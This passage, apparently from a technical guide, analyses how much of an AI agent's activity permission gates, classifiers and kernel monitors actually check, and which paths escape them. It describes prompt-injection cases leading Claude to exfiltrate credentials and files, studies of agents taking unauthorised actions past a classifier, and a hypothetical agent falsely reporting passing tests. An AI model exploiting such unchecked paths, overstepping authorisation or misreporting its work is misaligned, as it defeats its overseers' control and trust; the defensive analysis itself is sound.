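| Program that keeps running after the call returns | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Effect of the model's output without a tool call | no | depends | depends | no | yes |
| Protocol request other than a tool call | depends | depends | depends | no | yes |
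| Request from a tool server back to the harness | no | no | no | no | yes |

The harness's permission system checks five paths unconditionally, while the simplest gateway checks one and the fullest checks three. The kernel position checks 13. Five paths go unchecked at every placement with less coverage than the kernel: direct file and network use by a tool, local helpers, scheduled jobs, background programs, and requests from a tool server back to the harness.

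"Depends" in the table means that the result varies with how the team connects the parts. For example, the harness checks work handed to another agent if that agent shares the harness's dispatcher or inherits its configuration, as sub-agents do in Metis. The kernel detects a scheduled job only if the job reaches a hook when it later runs.

A gate with a wider view has less information about each action. A gateway can read the contents of a tool call, and the harness also has the session's history. At the kernel level, file names and network addresses are available, but they aren't linked to a tool or session and are mixed with activity from unrelated programs. The developers also sorted existing products by placement, mostly from documentation. Gateways were the largest group, and ActPlane was the only enforcement system they classified at the kernel level.

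These counts depend on how the developers divided up the paths. The only path the kernel can't observe at all changes nothing outside the harness's memory, so many gate owners wouldn't count it as an effect. The developers also use Claude Code's file tools as their example of a tool that uses files directly, but a Claude Code hook can check a call to Write before it runs, as Anthropic's "Write|Edit" example showed. The hook doesn't check the later disk operation, but for a simple file tool the call describes the effect well enough. Arguably, then, four paths go unchecked in Claude Code rather than five.

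### What happened to the fifteen actions

For the combined placement, the developers used the Pi harness's permission system and a gateway from Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit. For the kernel, they used ActPlane. Seven of the 15 actions were tool calls, and the other eight covered file writes, program starts, credential access and direct network connections.

| Actions | Checked by harness and gateway | Checked by ActPlane |
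|---|---|---|
| 7 tool calls | 7 | 0 |
| 2 direct network connections | 0 | 1 |
| 6 file writes, program starts and credential accesses | 0 | 6 |
| All 15 | 7 | 7 |

The derived table lists the harness as checking programs that the harness itself starts, but it missed these program starts, apparently because they did not go through its tool dispatcher and so belong to a different path. ActPlane checked seven actions, allowed six and killed one, which was a program start.

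ActPlane missed all seven tool calls, although the derived results count them as checked at the kernel position. A kernel control checks a path only if it has a hook there, and ActPlane had no hook for these calls. It also missed one of the network connections because of a documented gap in its hooks. The 13 paths in the derived table are therefore the most that a kernel control could check, and a real product may check far fewer. ActPlane also failed to load on two of the kernel versions the developers tried, where it would have checked nothing.

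The two systems missed different actions, so together they would have checked 14 of the 15. This figure is calculated from their separate results, because nobody ran them together. It suggests that an operator choosing a second control should look for one that covers different paths from the first, even if it scores no higher.

The results don't seem to depend much on the harness. When the developers replaced Pi with OpenClaw, a separately written harness, behind the HTTP gateway, the counts were identical.

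The test exercised only four of the 15 paths, so most of the derived table, including every "depends", is based on analysis alone. The framework replayed the same actions each time instead of using a language model. This makes the results repeatable, but the test can't show how often an agent would use each path.

The share of an agent's effects that a gate checks depends on how the agent works, so seven out of 15 is not a coverage rate for real work. If 95% of an agent's effects came from tool calls like those in the test, the harness and gateway would check about 95% of its effects and ActPlane at most 5%. For an agent that works mostly through background programs, ActPlane would check a far larger share than the harness.

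### Whether combining placements below the kernel adds coverage

The developers conclude that combining placements below the kernel gives a control more information about each action but no more coverage. They reason that five paths escape every one of these placements, so no combination can check them. This is true of those five paths, but combining placements might still increase coverage of the other ten.

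The paper's table supports the conclusion for a team that already uses harness permissions. Those permissions always check every path that a gateway always checks, so adding a gateway doesn't increase the number of paths that are always checked. But a team that starts with an HTTP gateway and adds harness permissions goes from one such path to five.

A gateway can also add conditional coverage. If a tool in the harness calls a tool server itself, harness permissions miss the inner call, but a gateway can check it if the tool sends it that way. Harness permissions also miss protocol requests other than tool calls, which a gateway covers if it evaluates them. The table marks both paths as conditional for the HTTP gateway alone, but as bypassed for harness permissions combined with that gateway. This looks like a mistake, since adding harness permissions doesn't remove the gateway.

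In the gateway runs, the network filter prevented both direct network connections. If it did the same beside the harness and gateway, six actions would take effect without a check instead of eight. Coverage would still be seven out of 15, because prevented actions do not count as checked. With ActPlane added as well, all 15 actions would be either checked or prevented, though nobody has tested this combination either.

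### Counting the release assistant's effects

To get a coverage rate for real work, a team has to count its own agent's effects. For example, the release assistant's team could measure its first setup, which left update_ticket outside the gate and labelled fetch_url read-only. The following counts are invented. The team collects a month's effects from the mail server, the issue tracker, the build server and the kernel records of its own machines. It finds 200 effects and looks for a gate decision on each.

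| Source of the effect | Effects | Did the gate check them? |
|---|---|---|
| Calls to write_file, send_email and deploy | 120 | yes |
| Calls to update_ticket | 30 | no, the tool is not instrumented |
| Calls to fetch_url | 20 | no, the tool has a read-only label |
| Programs that run_tests started | 30 | no, the call did not show the effect |

Tool calls showed 170 of the 200 effects. Of those, 140 came from instrumented tools, and 120 of these came from tools labelled mutating. The coverage formula gives

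coverage = 170/200 × 140/170 × 120/140 = 60%

The intermediate numbers cancel, leaving 120/200, or 60%, but the team can see from the separate factors where the gaps are. Checking the effects of update_ticket as well would raise coverage to 75%, and adding those of fetch_url would raise it to 85%. Coverage would stay there until the team dealt with run_tests.

The gate worked as configured throughout the month and checked every call to an instrumented mutating tool. In this example, each checked call had one effect. The team could therefore report coverage anywhere from 60% to 100%, depending on the denominator.

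| What the team counts | Gate checked | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Calls to instrumented mutating tools | 120 of 120 | 100% |
| Effects visible in calls to instrumented tools | 120 of 140 | 86% |
| Effects visible in any tool call | 120 of 170 | 71% |
| All recorded effects | 120 of 200 | 60% |

All four figures are correct, but only the last measures how much of the assistant's activity was checked, and it alone requires a record from outside the harness. A fifth figure would count every tool call. If the assistant made 2,000 calls, mostly to read files, the gate checked 6% of them, which would be a concern only if the team wanted every read checked.

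The team also has to decide what counts as one effect. The scheduled job that notified four thousand customers could count as one effect or as four thousand. If it had run in the same month, coverage would have been about 60% under the first rule and 3% under the second. Either rule is defensible, but the team should choose one before it sees the results.

If the 200 effects are a random sample from a longer period, the 95% confidence interval around 60% is about 53% to 67%. The interval does not account for effects that the record missed. If the record and the gate both missed another 40 effects, true coverage would be 50%.

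### Weighting effects by harm

A plain count treats a corrected typo like a broken deployment. The team can instead give each effect e a weight w_e for the harm it could do. If c_e is 1 when the gate checked the effect and 0 when it did not, then

weighted coverage = Σ w_e c_e / Σ w_e

Suppose 20 of the 120 checked effects were deployments or emails to outsiders. The team gives each of these a weight of 10 and every other effect a weight of 1. The checked effects then have a total weight of 300 out of 380, so coverage rises from 60% to 79%.

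Now suppose that two of the 200 effects were deletions that run_tests made in the shared archive folder, and the team raises their weight to 100 each. The total weight becomes 578, and coverage falls to 52%. In a month without those deletions, the team would have reported 79% for the same gate.

A team could grade harm on a scale like the one in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). On that scale, 0 is a fully reversible change in the local workspace, 7 is harm comparable to deleting rows from a production database, and 10 is irreversible harm to the whole company. But using these grades directly as weights would be unwise, since a 10 could easily be a thousand times worse than a 1.

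Reporting coverage separately for each level of harm is safer. In the example, the gate checked 20 of the 22 serious effects (91%) and 100 of the other 178 (56%). The team should also describe the two serious effects that the gate missed, because they were the worst of the month.

### What a test without misses supports

A team can also test coverage directly, by causing harmless effects on purpose and looking for a gate decision on each. If n independent tests reveal no miss, the same calculation as for an agent's clean runs gives a 95% upper bound p on the gate's miss rate:

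p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because −ln(0.05) is very close to 3. Thirty clean tests support a claim that the miss rate is below about 10%, and 300 support a claim that it is below about 1%. At a 1% miss rate, an agent that causes 200 effects a month would still cause two unchecked ones on average.

Medical researchers use the same bound when a drug trial finds no cases of a side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* says reviewers should also ask how thorough the methods for detecting side effects were. The same question applies to a gate. If the team's effect record shows only a share d of the misses, the bound becomes 3/(n × d). For example, if the record shows half of them, 300 clean tests give a bound of 2% rather than 1%.

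The bound applies only to the kinds of cases the tests represent. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, explains that researchers can calculate the bound separately for subgroups of patients. Similarly, if only 30 of the 300 tests used update_ticket, the bound for that tool is 10%. If none did, the tests support no claim about it. For a bound on the assistant's overall miss rate, the team should choose a mix of tests that roughly matches the mix of effects the assistant causes.

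The tests also have to be independent. Sending the same email 300 times through a gate that always behaves the same way counts as one test, so the formula doesn't apply to *guardscope*'s fixed actions. If a test reveals a miss, the team can fix the cause but should then start a new count with new tests, because the old ones influenced the fix.

Finally, a low average miss rate gives little protection against an attacker who plants instructions in what the agent reads. The attacker looks for a path the gate misses, however rarely the agent uses it in ordinary work, so which paths the team tested matters more than how many tests it ran.

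### Coverage and correct decisions

An experiment Anthropic published in August 2026 shows how much the quality of a check can vary even when coverage is complete. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew the vendor was evaluating them, but not what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran.

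The testers stopped the planted command in 143 of the 1,053 cases (13.6%). Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Every command reached both a tester and the classifier, so the difference came entirely from their decisions.

The testers also became less careful as they worked. They stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The classifier's rate did not change with the length of the session.

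Also requiring a person's approval would have stopped very few additional commands. The classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers stopped six that the classifier allowed. It follows that both stopped 137 commands and neither stopped the remaining 110. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 89.6% of the commands, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone.

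Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, published these results when it made auto mode the default. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer with a production database. A release manager who sees three requests a day might do much better than 13.6%. But the experiment shows that a person's approval is weak evidence of safety when requests are frequent.

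For the release assistant, incomplete coverage would lower both rates. If its dangerous effects reach the gate as often as its other effects do, 60% of the time, the gate would stop about 8% of them at the testers' rate (0.60 × 13.6%) and about 53% at the classifier's rate from the same experiment (0.60 × 89%).

The classifier's miss rate also varies with the actions it judges. Anthropic's earlier account, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports that the classifier missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions that the agent had attempted in real sessions. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it.

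Ji and colleagues gave auto mode a harder test, which also measured how many actions the classifier checked. They wrote 128 requests to delete old code branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or delete stored files. Many requests were vague about which items the user meant, but a fixed rule determined which ones the agent had permission to change. The agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 actions that changed something. Of these, 93 were file edits inside the project, which skip the classifier, so the classifier covered the other 160, or 63%. The researchers took the actions from the conversation logs, so this figure leaves out indirect effects that the logs did not show.

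The actions included 142 that went beyond what the user had authorised:

| Unauthorised actions | Total | Blocked | Allowed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the classifier | 91 | 27 | 64 | 70.3% |
| Skipped the classifier | 51 | 0 | 51 | 100% |
| All | 142 | 27 | 115 | 81.0% |

On this test, better decisions would have stopped more unauthorised actions than better coverage. In total, 115 unauthorised actions went ahead. If the classifier had also seen the file edits and judged them as well as it judged the rest, about 100 would still have gone ahead. If it had judged everything it saw perfectly but still not seen the edits, 51 would have gone ahead. In the branch-deletion tasks, the classifier saw every action and still allowed 17 of the 22 unauthorised ones.

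The classifier also blocked 22 of the 69 authorised actions it checked (32%). Making it stricter to reduce the misses would probably block even more legitimate work.

Ji and colleagues designed the requests to be difficult, so their miss rates don't contradict Anthropic's. They ran each request once with one model, and another language model judged the actions. A person who checked 50 of its judgements agreed with 44. The coverage figure also reflects the test environment. When the usual command for cancelling a job or deleting stored files was missing, the agent often instead edited a project file that listed them. In a real cluster, editing such a list might have no effect on the jobs. But some teams manage their infrastructure through files in the project, where an edit can be as serious as a command.

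Anthropic exempts edits inside the project to avoid delays and because people can review them later in version history. This makes sense for source code, but a later review doesn't help if another program acts on the file first. In the more recent version of Claude Code that *Shall We Approve?* (2026) used as a baseline, permitted file operations inside the working directory still skipped the classifier.

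## Ways to close the gaps, and what each leaves open

In the invented month, 80 of the release assistant's 200 effects bypassed the gate: 30 through update_ticket, 20 through fetch_url and 30 through programs that run_tests started. Better rules inside the gate would not have caught any of them, so the team has to change where checks run, what the assistant can reach, or when an effect becomes final.

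The table lists six ways to close the gaps. The gate fires only if a call shows the effect (R), the tool is instrumented (I), and the harness classifies the call as mutating (M).

| Remedy | What it intercepts | Conditions it repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse unregistered tools | calls that the harness dispatches | I, and M if unlabelled tools count as mutating |
| Isolate the agent and force its traffic through the gate | network traffic from every program in the sandbox | R and I for network effects, M if the gate checks every request |
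| Keep credentials outside the agent | requests to services that require a login | R and I for those services |
| Enforce permissions at the resource | every request that reaches the resource | all three, for that resource |
| Check operations in the kernel | file access, program starts and connections on the machine | all three, for operations that the hooks reach |
| Hold effects until someone can validate them | whatever already reaches the check | none, but the check has more evidence |

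### Refusing tools and calls by default

A registry stops the assistant from calling unregistered tools. Default refusal also blocks registered tools unless a written rule permits the call. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control* reports guidance from specialists at AWS and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, who call default refusal the most critical design pattern for securing agents. It works even when a planted instruction has taken over the model, because the model does not decide whether a call runs.

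Default refusal would have blocked update_ticket until the team connected it to the gate and wrote a rule for it. That addresses 30 of the 80 missed effects, but not the 30 that came from run_tests, because the team registered that tool and permits its use. Default refusal also can't stop a hosted tool in the middle of a model's reply, so the team has to leave unwanted hosted tools off the list it offers the model.

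The gate must also refuse calls when its checker fails. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026) proposes an open specification for systems that check agents' actions before they run. It forbids any mode in which a failure lets a call skip the policy. Copilot's hooks, which let calls continue after a timeout, would not meet this requirement, and neither would Vibe's default setting.

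Some agents run entirely on a vendor's servers, where the customer controls neither the harness nor the network. For these, Errico wants vendors to consult the customer's policy service before every tool runs and to wait for the answer. If the vendor offers no such hook, the customer can only put checks on the tools and services it exposes to the agent.

### Isolation with a single way out

A team can run the agent and every program it starts in an environment with one route to the outside, and put the gate on that route. The gate then checks traffic regardless of which tool caused it. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* argues for enforcing such limits through the operating system, which applies them to every process in the sandbox, however it started.

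NVIDIA's red team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses, considers three limits mandatory:

- The agent can reach only known-good network destinations, so that it can't send secrets elsewhere or give an outsider remote control of the machine.
- The agent can't write files outside its workspace, because some of those files run automatically and others determine where programs send data.
- The agent can't write to configuration files anywhere, including inside the workspace.

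The last limit matters because project settings files can define a coding agent's hooks and the commands that start its MCP servers, which often run outside the sandbox. Other files list the commands that the agent may run without asking, or hold standing instructions that later sessions load. If someone commits a bad configuration to a shared repository, it also affects everyone who clones it. NVIDIA therefore doesn't allow the agent to make such edits even with the user's approval, and wants people to make them by hand. The gate itself may depend on this rule, because if write_file can change the file that defines the gate's hooks, one approved edit can switch the gate off.

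Reading a configuration file too early can do similar damage. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, describes vulnerabilities in which Claude Code processed a project's settings before asking the user whether to trust the folder. A hook that a stranger had committed to the project could run at start-up. Claude Code now reads those settings only after the user agrees.

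NVIDIA suggests arranging the rules in tiers to keep approvals rare. Company-wide prohibitions come first, and no user can override them. The agent may then read and write freely in its workspace, except for configuration files, and perform a short list of specific operations outside it. Anything else needs approval each time, because a single approval isn't adequate for later actions of the same kind.

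Anthropic similarly argues for limiting the agent's environment, partly based on its own records. Users of Claude Code approved about 93% of permission requests. Adding a sandbox with no network access by default reduced requests by 84%, because the agent could work inside it without asking.

In an internal Anthropic exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked routine but included a step that sent cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 attempts. Defences that compare an action with the user's request had no mismatch to detect, because the user had asked for the transfer. Anthropic concludes that only controls in the environment could have stopped this, by blocking the outgoing request whatever its purpose and keeping the credentials file out of Claude's reach. The exercise repeated a single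 prompt, so it can't show how often others would succeed, but it does show that a user's instruction is not always a safe standard for judging an action.

Isolating an agent in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, limits only what runs inside it. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, originally ran entirely in a virtual machine. Anthropic later moved the agent's main loop out because the product was unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start. It also moved local MCP servers out, partly because some had to work with other programs on the user's computer. Code that the agent writes still runs inside, but the virtual machine no longer limits what those MCP servers do, so an operator needs another check on them, such as an ordinary tool-call gate.

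Cowork's virtual machine also reduces visibility, because the monitoring software that companies run on employees' computers can't inspect the inside of it. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this is not live monitoring.

### "Stop Means Stop" and SoundGate

Suppose the release assistant requests two calls in one reply, deploy to release version 4.2 and update_ticket to tell a customer that the version is live. The gate holds the deployment for the release manager's approval, but the ticket update may run while she is still reading. If it does and she refuses the deployment, the assistant will have wrongly told the customer that the version is live.

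Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested whether six agent frameworks prevent this. The tests used small workflows without a language model and recorded exactly when each effect happened. CrewAI had no approval step before a tool runs. In the other five (LangGraph in Python, its JavaScript version, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework and the OpenAI Agents SDK), an approval request paused its own branch while an action on a parallel branch went ahead.

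To check that this didn't depend on hand-picked examples, Khan ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows in LangGraph. The 577 effects scheduled in the same step as the approval request all happened during the pause. None of the 331 parallel effects scheduled for later steps did, nor did any of the 363 effects that came after the approval on the same path.

Other stop controls failed too. When LangGraph resumes after an approval, it reruns the paused step from the beginning, so an email the step sent before the pause is sent again. In all five Python frameworks, a tool running on a separate thread could still complete its action after the user had seen the run cancelled.

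Khan then let language models choose the calls, on three tasks likely to produce parallel requests:

| Model | Runs | Effects during the pause | With SoundGate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 300 | 133 (44%) | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 300 | 56 (19%) | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 300 | 26 (9%) | 0 |
| DeepSeek (deepseek-chat) | 300 | 0 | 0 |

The percentages mainly measure how often each model requests several calls at once. The test workflow put the approval request on one branch and the consequential action on another, so the action was bound to escape approval whenever the model requested both together. This happened all 215 times. On τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks that Khan did not write, the models mostly made changes one at a time. GPT-4o combined two or more changes in 9 of the 52 replies that included a consequential call, and Claude never did. The problem is therefore probably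 uncommon in ordinary work with these models, but 45 of the benchmark's 115 retail tasks require at least two changes, and a model that requests them together would trigger it.

SoundGate is Khan's repair. It is a separate program outside the framework, and every tool must ask it for permission immediately before causing an effect. The tool submits an identifier for the run, a key for the effect and a flag that specifies whether the effect needs approval. SoundGate then applies these rules in order:

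1. If someone has cancelled the run, refuse.
2. If it has already released an effect with the same run and key, refuse.
3. If a person has rejected that effect, refuse.
4. If the effect needs approval, hold it.
5. Otherwise, release it.

A tool that finishes after a cancellation breaks the first rule, and a repeated email breaks the second. But the ticket update waits only if the team has flagged it as needing approval, because SoundGate holds individual effects rather than pausing the whole run. A wrong label therefore still lets an effect through. SoundGate also receives only a key for the email, not its text, so it can enforce a person's decision but can't check the content.

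A wrapper of about 22 lines connects a Python tool to SoundGate, but a developer can forget to add it, as with any gate's wrapper. Khan therefore uses the Linux kernel to make SoundGate the only network destination that tools can reach. One method puts the tools and SoundGate in an isolated network with no route outside. The other attaches filters to the tool's group of processes to block connections and individual messages to any other address. An unwrapped tool then fails with a network error the first time it runs, instead of running without a check.

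These network limits don't cover effects that leave a tool by other channels:

| Channel | What stops an effect that bypasses SoundGate |
|---|---|
| Network traffic | the isolated network or the address filters |
| Writes to shared files | a rule against all file writes, or one that allows them only in a work folder |
| Messages to other local programs | a filter on system calls, the requests a program makes to the kernel |
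| Shared memory | the same kind of filter |
| Any channel without a rule | only the developer's use of the wrapper |

In a test with an unwrapped stand-in tool, the extra filter blocked a file write, a local message and a shared-memory channel, all of which worked without it. The five Python integrations also passed their tests inside the isolated network. But a real email has to leave that network. If a tool can reach only SoundGate, another component must carry the released message to the mail server, and the confined tests could not test that step because they had no outside services. That component would need to confirm that it is sending the message the release manager approved.

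In 20 customer-service sessions with automatic approval, SoundGate released all 20 legitimate changes and added a median of only 1.1 milliseconds to each. The kernel limits work only on Linux, and Khan says the guarantee holds only if every effect passes through SoundGate.

### Keeping credentials outside the agent

Another way to make an unchecked route useless is to remove the passwords it needs. Suppose a separate program, called a credential broker, holds the password that the build server requires for deployments. The assistant calls deploy, the gate approves the call, and the broker adds the password and sends the request. If a test program contacts the build server directly, the server refuses the request because the test program has no password. This prevents unchecked deployments, but coverage may not change because the gate still doesn't check the direct request.

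NVIDIA recommends supplying secrets this way instead of leaving them in the agent's environment. In Cowork, the user's credentials stay in the host computer's keychain, and the virtual machine receives a session token with limited rights that Anthropic can revoke separately. Errico suggests issuing a narrow credential for each action. With a broad credential, a small mistake can have large consequences, for example when a calendar tool has administrator access to a company's entire office suite.

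A broker can't protect a service that requires no login, such as a build page that starts a build for any visitor. It also can't stop someone from supplying a different credential. Cowork's network rules had to allow traffic to Anthropic's API because the product depends on it. An outside researcher showed how to exploit this with a malicious file in the user's workspace that contained instructions and an attacker's key for the same API. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to the attacker's account. The proxy allowed the upload because it checked only the destination, which was on the approved list.

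Anthropic now has a proxy inside the virtual machine that passes requests to this interface only if they carry the session's own token. It also concludes that approving a domain allows every function it offers, so a team should review what an agent could do there as well as who runs the domain. The virtual machine and other widely used security components had worked as intended, while the earlier custom proxy failed.

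### Permissions at the database, repository or service

A check at the resource applies to every request that arrives, whether it came from a tool call, a test program or a scheduled job, and regardless of how the harness labels the tool. If the assistant's database account can only read, a query that tries to delete orders fails even if the team labelled execute_sql read-only. A repository that rejects unreviewed changes to the main branch also rejects them when they come from a script that run_tests started. The build server could require a separate authorised request to start a build instead of letting a page visit start one.

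To limit what an agent can read, the AWS and SANS specialists recommend that the database query itself apply the user's permissions, before any result enters the model's context. The model can't reveal a record it never received, whereas an instruction to withhold one can fail. The specialists also recommend keeping unalterable backups in storage the agent's credentials can't reach. Backups don't block any action, but they can make it possible to recover from a deletion the checks missed.

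The resource usually receives an account name, and perhaps a role, but no record of the task. If the assistant uses the release manager's account, the repository accepts any change she could make. A separate account with fewer rights helps, but it may still permit more than the task requires. Permissions also apply to one service at a time, so they miss calls that are harmless individually but harmful together, as in Errico's example of an agent that reads customer records and then emails them to a partner.

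This remedy also needs cooperation from whoever runs the service. The team can set detailed rules in its own database, but the outside issue tracker may offer only "can edit tickets" or "cannot edit tickets".

### Kernel checks, and the trade between reach and meaning

The kernel is the place to check local effects that never appear in a tool call, as ActPlane does, but a kernel check has little information about what those effects mean. For example, an agent might delete several files because a user asked it to clean up test data, or delete the same files because of instructions in a stranger's email. The operations are identical at the kernel level, where neither the request nor the email is available.

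Errico rates three positions for a check as follows:

| | Gateway | Inside the agent's software | Kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance to bypass | high | medium | very high |
| Information about the action's meaning | high | very high | low |
| Information about the session | limited | full | none |

These ratings are judgements based on the design of each position, not measurements. The gateway rating also assumes that the network forces all tool traffic through gateways.

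AARM, Errico's specification, requires some decisions to take account of the session. A kernel check alone can't do that, so it isn't sufficient under AARM. It can still enforce absolute prohibitions, such as never connecting to a known malicious address. For ordinary decisions, Errico recommends a gateway or a check inside the agent's software, with a kernel check as a backstop.

The argument for layers is sound, but it is easy to overstate. Errico writes that an attacker would have to get past several layers to break a rule undetected. This is true only of effects that several layers check. If two checks each cover 80% of effects, together they cover anywhere from 80% to 100%, depending on whether their gaps coincide. If the gaps were independent, the figure would be

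1 − (0.2 × 0.2) = 96%

In *guardscope*'s test, the tool-level controls and ActPlane checked different actions. Adding ActPlane to the tool-level controls would have greatly widened coverage, but no action would have been checked by both. A team that wants a second chance to stop a bad deployment needs two controls that both check deployments.

Earlier monitors also show that enforcement near the kernel can still be flawed. System-call interposition, an older technique for confining programs, puts a monitor between a program and the kernel to check its requests. After building such a sandbox several times, Garfinkel (2003) warned in *Traps and Pitfalls* that a developer who overlooks the pitfalls can produce a tool that is easy to circumvent.

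Problems with incomplete state and indirect paths carry over to agents. A monitor often keeps its own record of which files and connections a program has open, and if that record differs from the kernel's, the monitor applies the right rule to the wrong object. A tool-call gate that relies on a delayed copy of the conversation has a similar weakness. An indirect path arises when a program that can't open a file gets another program to open it, as with a confused deputy.

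The last is a race condition, in which something changes between the check and the action. A file name may refer to one file when the monitor checks it and another when the kernel opens it. Watson's *Exploiting Concurrency Vulnerabilities in System Call Wrappers* later demonstrated attacks of this general kind on three monitoring systems. Links between files are a common cause, since a link inside an approved folder can point outside it. Garfinkel's remedy was to refuse to follow such links, which broke programs that depended on them. Anthropic says that Cowork must work out where a link leads before it checks the path. Metis's gate for mouse and keyboard input also has a small race when it reuses its last reading.

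Researchers are still working on the technique. *Clair Obscur* (Gómez Moreno, Moutafis and colleagues, 2025) presents a new system intended to address the technique's pitfalls. An operator should therefore test a kernel check on the operating system version in use.

### Holding effects until the evidence is in: Kairos

Some actions are hard to judge when they happen. For example, an installation guide might tell a coding agent to add a script that runs before each commit. The script could steal a private key, but many legitimate projects use such scripts, so refusing them all would obstruct ordinary work. *Kairos* lets the agent continue with a provisional copy of its files. If the script tries to send the key out when the agent makes a commit, Kairos refuses the request. It can then discard the script based on that evidence, before the script reaches the user's real folder.

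Kairos runs the agent in a small virtual machine and mediates three channels: files, network traffic and the terminal where the user communicates with the agent. New versions of files accumulate in a separate layer, so the user's working folder stays unchanged. Network traffic goes through a proxy that decrypts it. A tool call and a script therefore produce the same kinds of event at the boundary, and the agent's developer doesn't have to cooperate.

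A written policy decides most effects:

- If a rule forbids the effect, refuse it.
- If the values that steer it come from trusted sources, and its data may go to that destination, release it.
- Otherwise, defer it.

The steering values include the recipient of an email or the command to run. An email's summary can contain untrusted text, but its recipient has to come from a trusted source. A second decision-maker, either a person or a separate language model, handles the deferred effects but can't release anything the policy has refused.

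How long an effect can wait depends on its type. Kairos can keep a file change in the provisional layer. It can also hold a request that only needs an acknowledgement and give the agent a stand-in reply. If the agent needs the real answer, as when it fetches a page, the request has to be checked before it leaves. Kairos treats every GET request as needing a real answer. It would check a fetch_url call to the build page, but if the address came from the user's task and the request contained no sensitive data, the policy would release it and the build would start.

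The developers tested these decisions on three benchmarks with planted instructions:

| Benchmark and agent model | Attacks that succeeded, no defence | With Kairos |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4.1 | 47.0% | 2.7% |
| AgentDyn, GPT-4o | 37.8% | 1.7% |
| AutoDojo, GPT-4o-mini | 52.4% | 8.8% |

On AgentDojo without attacks, the agent completed 85.1% of its tasks with Kairos and 82.7% without it. A strict version that refused everything Kairos would have deferred stopped about as many attacks, but the agent completed only 42.7% of tasks with it. The policy therefore provided most of the security, and deferring effects for a second decision let the agent finish tasks that the strict version blocked.

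Holding effects reduced task completion more on AgentDyn's open-ended tasks, where the share completed under attack fell from 55.5% to 37.1%. Tasks that continued past one held effect succeeded at 90% of their normal rate, and those with two or more at 62%, because later steps needed results that did not yet exist. In AutoDojo, where the attacker rewrites its instructions after each failure, the attacks that still worked exploited tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow a document. The deciding model treated the document's instructions as the user's wishes.

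These results don't measure how well the boundary catches indirect effects. The benchmarks use simulated tools, so the developers used an adapter that converted each tool call into an event for Kairos. Every action therefore arrived with a tool name and arguments, and R and I held by construction, as they did in the airline experiment by Reddy and colleagues. In a real deployment, Kairos would receive file operations and web requests and have to infer their purpose. The developers acknowledge this gap and note that suitable benchmarks don't yet exist. They also ran each configuration only once.

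In separate measurements, the boundary added about 1.9 milliseconds to each file operation and 1.15 milliseconds to each web request. On AgentDojo, the second model raised token use (the amount of text the models process) by 17.7% in normal runs and 33.6% under attack.

By design, Kairos releases all traffic to the model provider, because the agent can't work without reaching the model. If the provider also runs hosted tools, their effects start on its servers, where Kairos can't hold them.

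Khan points out that while a gate holds an effect, other branches of the agent's work can continue reading and planning, so a plan may rest on information that the pending decision will change. Some actions also have several stages. If a gate releases a payment authorisation and a person later rejects the charge, the authorisation remains in place until someone cancels it.

### What gets through all the layers

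Even if the team adopts every remedy here, the assistant can still leak the security flaw from the confidential release plan by including it in a comment on a public ticket. The assistant runs in isolation, has no passwords of its own and can reach only the mail server, the issue tracker and a few other services, but it still needs to comment on public tickets. The issue tracker is on the approved list and the session token is valid, so the tracker correctly accepts the comment.

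Inspecting content can catch some of these cases. A proxy can search outgoing text for known secrets, but Kairos recognises data mainly by matching its text, so it may miss a secret the agent has paraphrased. FIDES would still block the comment, though it would also block many harmless actions. Anthropic warns that when a planted instruction causes a leak through a permitted service, the log shows only a successful, authorised request. The team can reduce the risk by assigning public posting to an agent that never reads confidential files.

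Effects inside a remote service, such as the issue tracker's emails to outsiders, happen after every check on the assistant has finished. Errico classes tools as only partly trusted because a system that checks calls can't prevent faults or malicious behaviour inside the tools. The team can turn off the tracker's notifications, ask the supplier for a log of what the tracker sends, or hold any comment that would trigger an email. The team can learn about the tracker's other automatic actions only from the supplier or by testing.

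An agent can also cause harm through a person who acts on its reply. The assistant might report that all tests passed when two failed, and the release manager might then deploy the version from her own account. The assistant has changed nothing outside its context and sent no data beyond the company's boundary, so the gate has nothing to check. *Kairos* explicitly excludes harm that comes from the agent's reply alone.

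Approvals have the same problem, because a person decides based on what the screen shows. Errico cites research in which attackers made an approval request misdescribe the action that would follow. A gate can reduce this risk by building the request from the actual arguments instead of the model's description. For the false test report, the release manager needs to read the results on the build server, where the assistant can't edit them.

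## Stating coverage limits beside a safety claim

Few teams will adopt all six remedies, and some effects get through even when they do. The release assistant's team therefore has to tell managers, customers and auditors what its gate doesn't cover. The easiest mistake is to draw a false conclusion about effects from a true statement about calls.

### The inference that fails, and one that works

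In the invented month, the gate checked all 120 calls to instrumented mutating tools, but it did not check the tests' deletion of files from the shared archive. A manager told only about the 120 calls might wrongly conclude that the gate checked everything harmful the assistant did.

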